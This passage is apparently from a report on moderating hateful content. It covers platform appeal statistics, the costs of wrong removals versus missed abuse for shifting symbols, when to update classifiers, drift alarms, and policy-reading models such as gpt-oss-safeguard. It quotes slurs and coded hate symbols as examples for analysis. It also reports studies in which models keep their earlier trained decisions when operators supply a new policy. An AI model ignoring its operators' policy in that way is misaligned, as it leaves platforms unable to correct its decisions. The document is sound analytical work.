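None of these figures is specific to hateful content, let alone to a single slur or symbol. The EU template requires them for each of the 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Snapchat had put 91% of its moderation decisions in an unclear "other" category, compared with 70% for Facebook and 49% for Instagram.

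Meta's older *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) is more useful for hateful content. It gives the number of EU decisions that users contested in the first half of 2025 and how many of them Meta reversed.

| | Decisions | Complaints | Reversed after a complaint | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removals for hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% |
| Removals for adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% |
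| Demotions for hateful conduct | 48,115 | 9,516 | 4,358 | 46% |

The 12% could mean that Facebook was usually right about hateful conduct, or that the people who handled the complaints repeated the original misreadings, as happened with the Instagram post about Arabic slurs. Meta warns that some restored posts were not removed by mistake, and that some posts removed by mistake are never restored.

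The report also gives the share of automated decisions that Meta later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For posts on Facebook, the share was higher in all 24 languages, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined figure is probably lower because it includes decisions about accounts. Facebook alone automatically closed 105 million accounts, mostly under its rules on account integrity, and including so many easy decisions can make a platform's overall error rate look low.

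Outside reviewers disagree with platforms more often. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 35 of the 77 hate speech removals it could review (45%), and 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech (70%). The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed internally. Like the Oversight Board's cases, these disputes don't show how often platforms are wrong about typical posts.

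### Who bears each error

Which error is more likely, and whom it harms, depends on the sign. The table compares the earlier cases. Its third column applies to a classifier that is out of date on the sign's meaning or lacks the context.

| Sign | Direction of change | Likelier error | Who bears it | Does an appeal repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepe the Frog | Harmless to partly hateful in the US; harmless to pro-democracy in Hong Kong | Wrong removal | People sharing jokes, Hong Kong protesters | Usually, if the reviewer knows the local meaning |
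| Reclaimed LGBTQ slurs | Insult to pride or closeness, but only for some speakers | Wrong removal | LGBTQ users | Sometimes; reviewers often repeat the mistake |
| The n-word | Insult to casual term among some Black speakers | Wrong removal of in-group posts | Black users | Uncertain, since group members disagree |
| Kolovrat | Pagan and neo-Nazi uses side by side | Wrong removal | Slavic pagans | Only if the context fits one of Meta's exceptions |
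| Odal rune | Letter to neo-Nazi emblem, with harmless uses continuing | Missed abuse | Jews, migrants and others whom neo-Nazis threaten | Only if specialists examine the post |
| Monkey emoji | Little change; both meanings are old | Missed abuse | Black people, including footballers | Not in the two cases the Board examined |
| Dog whistles | Ordinary phrase to code, often soon replaced | Missed abuse | The group the code targets | Rarely, because reviewers may not know the code |
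| Triple brackets | Antisemitic mark to protest within weeks | Wrong removal once the protest began | Jewish users and their supporters | Yes, but one post at a time |
| "From the river to the sea" | Disputed, with wider use after October 2023 | Depends on the platform's rule | Palestinians and their supporters, or Jews and Israelis | No, if the dispute is about the rule |
| "Shaheed" | Little change in meaning; Meta changed its rule | Wrong removal under the old rule | Mainly Arabic speakers | Not while the old rule applied |
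| "Snowflake", "gammon" | Harmless word gains an insulting sense | Missed abuse at first, wrong removal if a filter lists the word | Targets of the insult, or people discussing weather and food | Yes for literal uses |

An appeal helps most when the reviewer has context that the classifier lacked, such as what a frog means in Hong Kong. It helps much less when the reviewer has to apply the same faulty rule or doesn't know the symbol's coded meaning.

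Appeals also work less well for missed abuse than for wrong removals. The author of a removed post gets a notice, but the target of a coded insult has to find it, report it and then contest the platform's answer. Even if the challenge succeeds, the insult may stay up. RTÉ quotes Appeals Centre Europe as saying that the violating content stayed online in the vast majority of cases where platforms rejected or ignored its decisions.

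Some of this may improve in the EU, where Meta has promised to make reporting and complaints on Facebook and Instagram easier (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Ströbele Romero (2026) objects in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the changes don't solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions. A simpler form also won't help if the person reading the complaint doesn't recognize a dog whistle.

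### Milder actions than removal

A platform can also show a post to fewer people, put a warning screen over it, or remove it without a strike. These do less harm than removal with a strike when the post is acceptable, but often prevent less harm when it is abusive.

Suppose both errors are equally costly. Demoting an acceptable post does a quarter of the harm of removing it, and demoting an abusive one still leaves 40% of the harm of missing it. (These numbers, too, are only illustrative.) Demotion is then better than leaving the post up if

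0.25 × (1 − *p*) < 0.6 × *p*, or *p* > 29%,

and removal is better than demotion if

0.75 × (1 − *p*) < 0.4 × *p*, or *p* > 65%.

The platform would demote posts with a 29% to 65% probability of being abusive. In the example of the two groups, it would still remove everything when the pooled probability was 74%, but would demote the posts once that probability fell to 42%. If demotion did half the harm of a wrong removal and left half the harm of missed abuse, it would never be better than both removing a post and leaving it up, so a platform needs to measure these effects before it relies on demotion.

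Platforms already differ a lot in how they restrict content. According to the Danish study, YouTube removed content in 89% of its decisions, while TikTok and Pinterest mostly limited its visibility. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed hateful conduct about 19 times as often as it demoted it. It reversed 46% of contested demotions and 12% of contested removals. This would make sense if Facebook demotes posts when it is less sure that they break a rule, although Meta notes that it can also demote posts that don't break any.

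Demotion is easier to hide than removal, since a user whose post gets few views may assume that people weren't interested in it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge demotions, and Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about demotions and warning screens in March 2026. But few users will know that their post was demoted if the platform doesn't tell them.

The best action also depends on how the abuse reaches people. A warning screen suits a reclaimed slur, because it spares gay readers who find the word painful without deleting the speaker's post. Limiting recommendations suits an ambiguous picture of a rune, because such a picture does most of its harm by spreading. But neither measure does much to protect a footballer who finds monkey emojis under a family photo, because the intended target has already seen them. Hiding such a comment until someone has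 reviewed it would protect the player better, and would delay a harmless joke by only a few hours.

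## How often to update a classifier, and how

Milder actions limit the damage from each mistake, but a classifier makes more mistakes as language changes after its last update. Updating it takes staff time and money, so a platform has to decide how out of date it will let the classifier become.

### A simple schedule

Let K be the cost of one update, including collecting posts, paying annotators, training and testing. After the update, the classifier slowly gets worse. Assume that the harm it does per week grows at a steady rate *a*, so that it is *at* after *t* weeks. If the platform updates every T weeks, the harm between two updates adds up to *a*T²/2, or *a*T/2 per week on average. The average weekly cost is then

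K/T + *a*T/2.

Frequent updates make K/T large, and rare ones make *a*T/2 large. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −K/T² + *a*/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2K/*a*).

If an update takes 200 hours of work and weekly harm grows by 4 hours each week, the best interval between updates is √(400/4) = 10 weeks. The platform then averages 20 hours of update work and 20 hours of harm a week.

Measuring harm in hours is crude because it can count the time that users and reviewers lose to appeals and reports, but not a player's distress or a drag performer's lost booking. However, the total hours don't depend much on getting *a* right. If *a* is 16 instead of 4, the best interval is 5 weeks, for a total of 80 hours a week. If the platform kept updating every 10 weeks, the total would be 100 hours a week, only 25% more.

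The formula also assumes that each update brings the classifier fully up to date. If labeling and testing take three weeks, the new model is three weeks behind on its first day. That adds 3*a*, or 12 hours of harm a week, regardless of the interval between updates. Faster labeling can therefore reduce harm more than updating more often.

### When a meaning flips overnight

Harm can rise suddenly. The triple brackets went from a mark of antisemitic attacks to a widespread sign of protest within weeks. If a meaning changes at a random moment in a ten-week update cycle, the average wait for the next update is five weeks, and the longest is almost ten.

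If there were one flip a year, each causing 208 hours of harm a week until the platform updated, harm would grow by an average of 208/52 = 4 hours per week each week over many years. The formula would therefore still recommend updating every ten weeks, and the update work and harm would total 40 hours a week, or 2,080 a year. A platform that noticed each flip and released an update within a week would spend 200 hours on the update and suffer 208 hours of harm, for a total of 408 hours a year, plus the time spent watching for flips.

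Scheduled updates therefore suit gradual changes in meaning, such as the growing acceptance of "queer". Sudden changes require an alert and a fix that doesn't take ten weeks to prepare.

### Retraining on a sliding window

The standard update starts with a random sample of posts from a recent period, for instance the last six months. Annotators label the posts under the current rule, and engineers train a new model on them. The engineers then compare the new and old models on posts from the latest weeks that neither model was trained on, and release the new one if it does better. At the next update, the sampling period moves forward and the oldest posts are dropped.

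In the tests on Italian tweets, one month of recent tweets was better training data than a much larger set of old ones. But a short period contains few examples of rare signs. If one post in 10,000 contains an Odal rune, a random sample of 20,000 posts will include about two. The platform therefore has to collect extra posts with such signs. It also has to correct for the extra posts, or the model will treat the signs as more common than they are.

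### Continued pretraining on recent text

Labels are the expensive part of updating a classifier, so researchers have tried to update models with unlabeled text. In continued pretraining, engineers train a language model to predict hidden words in recent posts before they train it to classify. *TimeLMs* (2022) applied this to RoBERTa, a small language model, starting with 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019. It added 4.2 million tweets every three months, reaching about 124 million by the end of 2021. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift* (2023) counts 11 versions up to mid-2022. All of them kept RoBERTa's original vocabulary, so they had to build newly coined words from older pieces.

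A model that predicts recent words better doesn't necessarily classify text better. In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) compared models adapted to social media text in general with models adapted to text from a particular period, using a task other than hate speech detection. Matching the period helped the models predict hidden words but did not clearly improve classification, while using labels from the right period did. The new text had taught the models about events, but not about the changes in language that mattered for the task.

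Later results for TimeLMs are no more encouraging. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested versions trained to detect hate speech, along with other models, on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and described the TimeLMs versions as steadier over the years than the others. But the TimeLMs versions had an average macro F1 of 0.37, slightly below the 0.39 of a model that labeled every post harmless, and steadiness at that level is of little use. The posts were probably machine translations, which would make the test unfair to models trained on tweets.

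HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2026), in *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride*, tried further pretraining on the competition's posts about reclaimed slurs. It helped slightly in English and gave mixed results in Spanish and Italian. All of these models are small and most are several years old, so larger ones might benefit more. A platform could test this by following the design of *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024), which took models whose pretraining ended on different dates and fine-tuned each on labels from inside and outside the test period. This separates the effect of recent text from the effect of recent labels.

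### Drift alarms and what they miss

A drift alarm compares recent posts, or the scores a classifier gives them, with earlier ones and alerts staff when the difference is large. It needs no labels, so it can run every hour. It would have gone off in June 2016, when thousands of people added triple brackets to their screen names. It would also have gone off after October 7, 2023, when English posts containing "From the river to the sea" became many times more common, although people still dispute whether the slogan's meaning changed.

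Such an alarm monitors P*ₜ*(content), so it cannot detect a change that affects only P*ₜ*(label | content). If people keep posting the same pictures of a frog but start to mean something else by them, the classifier receives the same inputs and gives the same scores, so the alarm does not go off even if the meaning has completely reversed.

Detecting that kind of change requires only a few new labels. Suppose 10% of a platform's removals of posts containing a certain word are normally wrong. Each week, annotators relabel 50 randomly chosen removals, and an alarm goes off if at least 12 are wrong. If the true rate stays at 10%, false alarms occur in about 0.3% of weeks. If the rate jumps to 40%, the alarm has a 99% chance of going off in the first week. If the rate only doubles to 20%, the chance is 29% each week, so detection takes about three and a half weeks on average.

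The weekly sample also has to include posts that stayed up, or the alarm will miss new abuse. Covering 1,000 signs would take 50,000 labels a week for removals alone and produce about three false alarms a week. A platform would therefore have to check only the most common or most harmful signs weekly, and the others less often.

Successful appeals are an easier signal to collect, since users submit them unprompted. But they show only wrong removals, and only when the reviewer understands a sign that the classifier misclassified.

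### Small test sets by sign, community and date

An alarm shows that something has changed, but engineers also need to know whether a new model fixes the problem. A single large test set is poorly suited to this because its score averages over symbols, places and years. A model could improve on American frog pictures while getting worse on those from Hong Kong, and its average score might not change.

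A better approach is to build a small test set for each important sign and divide it by community and period. For the triple brackets, one part might contain attacks from May 2016, another the screen names of protesters in June, and a third the reversed brackets that both sides later used. Annotators who know the community label each post, and the platform records the date and the version of the rule they applied. The platform then reports wrong removals and missed abuse separately for each part.

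A hundred acceptable posts are enough to measure a 10% rate of wrong removals to within about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a serious failure but not a small improvement. Engineers must keep these test posts out of the training data. They should also keep the old sets when they add new ones, so they can check whether an updated model still correctly classifies posts that use a symbol's earlier meaning.

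### Moving thresholds

Changing a threshold takes minutes and is easy to undo. HB and colleagues did this at MultiPRIDE, the competition on reclaimed LGBTQ slurs. Their model scored how likely each post was to contain a reclaimed slur, with 0.5 as the usual cutoff. For each language, they tried many cutoffs on labeled validation posts and kept the one with the highest macro F1. The best values were 0.58 in English, 0.50 in Spanish and 0.42 in Italian, and they report that separate thresholds raised F1 by 2 to 5 percentage points without retraining. A cutoff chosen this way will usually perform a little better on the validation posts than on new ones.

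Thresholds can also correct for a change in how common abuse is, as long as abusive and acceptable posts each look the same as before. The correction is

new odds = old odds × (new share of abuse / new share of acceptable posts) / (old share of abuse / old share of acceptable posts).

Suppose a classifier's scores were accurate when 20% of posts with a certain sign were abusive. A score of 0.8 then meant odds of 4 to 1 that a post was abusive. If only 5% of the posts are now abusive, the same score means odds of about 0.84 to 1, or a probability of 46%. A platform that wants to be 80% sure before removing a post would have to raise its threshold from 0.80 to 0.95.

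Changing the threshold doesn't change the order in which a model ranks posts, though. HB and colleagues' system misclassified "Does this mean I can start calling you a faggot?" as reclamation and missed Italian posts in which people affectionately used *ricchione* for themselves and their friends. If the sarcastic question scores higher for reclamation than a friendly post, any threshold misclassifies at least one of them. When a symbol's meaning reverses, the model's whole ranking may be backwards.

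### Retrieving dated definitions

Another quick fix is to give a language model the sign's current meaning along with the post. The platform keeps entries for each sign that record who has used it, in what sense, where and when. When a post contains the sign, the system finds the entries for that community and date and adds them to the prompt. Correcting an entry takes effect at the next decision, without retraining.

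The team that won the English task at MultiPRIDE used a version of this. Ferrando and colleagues describe a knowledge graph of terms in several languages and a retrieval system that took each post's language into account. The result doesn't show how much the retrieved entries contributed, and even the winning system missed most of the reclaimed posts.

General definitions seem to be of limited help. When Chance and Chang audited models on three reclaimed slurs, they added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. F1 on reclaimed posts rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model but fell for Llama 3.1 and another general-purpose model. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model, both with the definitions, did better.

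The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations, which began to repeat words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion". Without the definitions, the explanations more often cited features of the post, such as emojis and hashtags. An explanation that repeats the policy's wording isn't evidence that the model applied the policy.

A dated entry about one sign might work better than a general definition because it supplies a fact the model may lack, but nobody in these studies tested that.

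### Classifiers that read a written policy

Some newer classifiers take the whole written rule as input, which makes updates quick, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) points out.

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and a smaller 20b version, which anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models reason about how a policy applies to content before deciding. OpenAI trained an earlier internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts.

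A policy-reading model lowers K in the schedule formula. If rewriting and testing a paragraph takes 8 hours instead of 200, the best interval between updates falls from ten weeks to two, and the average burden falls from 40 hours a week to 8. An emergency change could take a day.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than the new models, and that the new models are too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform receives. In some areas, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

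Using a fast classifier to choose which content goes to the model with the new rule has the same problem as Meta's second opinion, because a new insult that the fast classifier scores low never reaches that model. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are also text-only, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), so they can't classify a picture of a rune.

### How well policy-reading models do on real posts

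Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic independent test in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They labeled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its policy, including 1,000 chosen at random. On the random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 when given the full policy, compared with 0.41 for GPT-5.6 and 0.22 for Bluesky's existing system. Only about 27 of the random posts broke the rules, so a few posts could change these scores noticeably. The test also covers pornography, self-harm and rudeness as well as hate.

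Giving the models a policy with enforcement rules and exceptions, instead of short descriptions of each category, roughly halved how often they flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. Giving Gemini past decisions as examples worked about as well but cost almost three times as much.

Models built for safety did worse. Llama Guard 4, trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 under its own rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it was based on reached 0.44. Shieldstral, designed to accept new policies, found 96% of the violations but flagged 34% of the random posts. Majumdar and colleagues did not test what happens when a policy changes.

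Rules on slurs depend on exceptions, which are particularly difficult for models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list every rule that a chatbot conversation violated. In the easiest version, the rules were independent. A harder version added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrote everything in invented terms so that models couldn't rely on what they had already learned about safety. The table shows how often two of the models listed exactly the right rules.

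| | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

This scoring is harsh. The policies with exceptions had about 29 rules each, and a model that judged each rule correctly 87% of the time, with independent errors, would get the entire list right only 2% of the time. A platform often needs to know only whether a post broke any rule. But gpt-oss-safeguard improved a lot when asked about one rule at a time, and a platform could do the same by sending it only the rule on slurs and its exceptions. A common mistake was to apply an exception because a single phrase seemed to fit. With slurs, that could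 mean excusing an attack because the post mentions pride.

### Policies that contradict a model's training

When a sign's meaning or a platform's rule changes, the new policy may contradict what the model learned in training. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested such conflicts on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They recorded which of 500 posts each model would remove without a policy, then gave it either a more permissive or a stricter policy. On hate speech, the permissive policy reversed 51% of Llama's removals and 73% of Mistral's. The stricter policy reversed 48% of Llama's decisions to leave a post up and 58% of Mistral's.

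Further training on 1,500 examples of the strict policy seems to have made Llama follow it better, although Barreto and colleagues count the result as worse because Llama reversed fewer of its 127 decisions to leave posts up. They interpret the unchanged decisions as resistance from earlier training. Some of those decisions were probably correct, since the reported percentages imply that 99 of the 127 posts were neither hateful nor offensive, and the strict policy gave no reason to remove them. With the policy in the prompt alone, Llama reversed about 61 decisions, so it removed at least 33 harmless posts. After the further training it reversed only 21% of the decisions, but it removed 22 of the 28 hateful or offensive posts and only 5 of the other 99.

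A cleaner test is to delete the rule that a text violates and see whether the model now accepts the text. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) did this in *LPG* with conversations that only the deleted rules made unsafe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its answer to "safe" 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply custom policies, did so only 36% of the time. Its accuracy also fell from 82% to 74% when Li and colleagues reordered the rules, which should make no difference.

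When a platform takes a word off its slur list, as Meta did with *zamel*, a model that fails the way DynaGuard did might keep removing the word even though the new policy is correct. A small addition to a policy could also change decisions that its writers didn't mean to change. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that models' answers differed more when two definitions emphasized different things, such as exceptions in one and implicit hate in the other.

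Before relying on a model that reads a written policy, a platform should test it on the same posts under two versions of the policy that call for opposite decisions. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) provides such a test for images and scores whether the decision changes when only the policy does. If the model gives the same answer under both versions, rewriting the policy won't fix its mistakes.

### Learning from past removals and false reports

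Platforms often train new classifiers on earlier moderation decisions, so old mistakes can become training labels. For example, an outdated classifier might remove all 1,000 posts that contain a reclaimed word, even though 700 of them are acceptable. If a tenth of the 700 authors appeal and half of those appeals succeed, the platform restores 35 posts, and its records still label the other 965 as violations. A classifier trained on these records would learn from labels that mark 96.5% of posts with the word as abusive, when the true figure is 30%.

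The Bluesky test suggests how unreliable such records can be. In a sample of posts that Bluesky had labeled, annotators judged about 16% to be acceptable. They also judged 35% of similar unlabeled posts to be violations. These posts were unusually difficult, but a platform that treated every unlabeled post as acceptable would include many such errors in its training data.

Using the same tool at several stages makes errors harder to notice. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers used Perspective API to label data, filter language models' training text, and evaluate the resulting models. A model that had learned Perspective API's mistakes could therefore score higher for repeating them.

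A platform can break this loop by sending a small random sample of posts to annotators who don't see the classifier's score or any earlier decision. The sample should include posts that the classifier would normally remove automatically.

Organized false reporting can also distort the training data. If a group reports 500 harmless posts by drag performers and reviewers wrongly uphold 10% of the reports, 50 posts get the wrong label. If the platform trains on all 500 decisions, nine in ten of these posts are still labeled acceptable, but if it keeps only the upheld reports, the model is trained on 50 false violations and none labeled acceptable to balance them. Meta generally adds data from user reports every day, so a false reporting campaign could affect its classifiers quickly. It would be safer to use reports to decide which posts people review, count each post once however many people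 report it, and have a second reviewer check posts from a sudden wave of reports.

### Forgetting older senses

A sliding window eventually drops every example of a meaning that people have stopped using. This saves training time, but the meaning may return, as a faded dog whistle can. A model may also lose a harmless meaning. If nearly every recent example of an emoji comes from a football scandal, retraining on those posts alone could make the model classify the emoji in a zoo video as abuse.

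The usual remedy is to mix a small sample from earlier periods into each new training set. Too much old data can hurt performance, as when adding the 2015–2017 tweets slightly lowered the Italian models' scores. The old posts also need labels that fit the current rule, and the model should receive each post's date so it can learn that the same sign meant different things in different years.

### Judging old posts by today's meaning

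After an update, a platform can run the new classifier on everything already online. A cartoon frog posted in 2012 then gets a score based on how people used the frog in 2016. The person who posted it could not have foreseen the later meaning, and few people may still see the post.

One reason to judge an old post by its current meaning is that people still read it today. Someone who finds an old swastika joke in a search result may be as hurt by it as by a new one. That is a reason to remove or hide the post, but not to punish its author. A platform could judge old posts mainly by what they meant when they were written, give no strikes for later changes in meaning, and rescan its archive only for signs that do serious harm.

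Rescanning can change many decisions at once. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that rescoring a set of test prompts with a newer version of Perspective API roughly halved the number that counted as toxic. Rescoring the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, also changed the models' ranking. A platform should therefore record which version of the model and the rule produced each decision, and have people check a sample of the changes before it deletes anything.

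### What is known about real schedules

Companies publish little about how often they update their classifiers. Meta says it audits its slur lists every year and adds to its training data daily, but it has never completed a systematic audit of some of its symbol lists. Adding data daily also doesn't mean that Meta trains and releases a new model daily. OpenAI often starts a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks, but it gives no timetable.

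Jigsaw announced updates to Perspective API only in an online group, and said it could not announce all of them there. Users could not stay on an older version. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language justified the retraining, but they object that users could not tell when or how their results had changed.

As of early December 2026, Perspective API is still running, but it will shut down at the end of the month. It stopped accepting requests for new access or higher limits after February and offers no direct help to users moving to another service. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, and its users included The New York Times and Vox Media.

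Sites that still use Perspective API will be forced to move to another model. A threshold of 0.8 on Perspective API doesn't carry over to another model's scale, so each site will have to choose new thresholds from its own labeled posts. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A site could run a replacement on some of the same texts and have people review those on which the two models disagree most.
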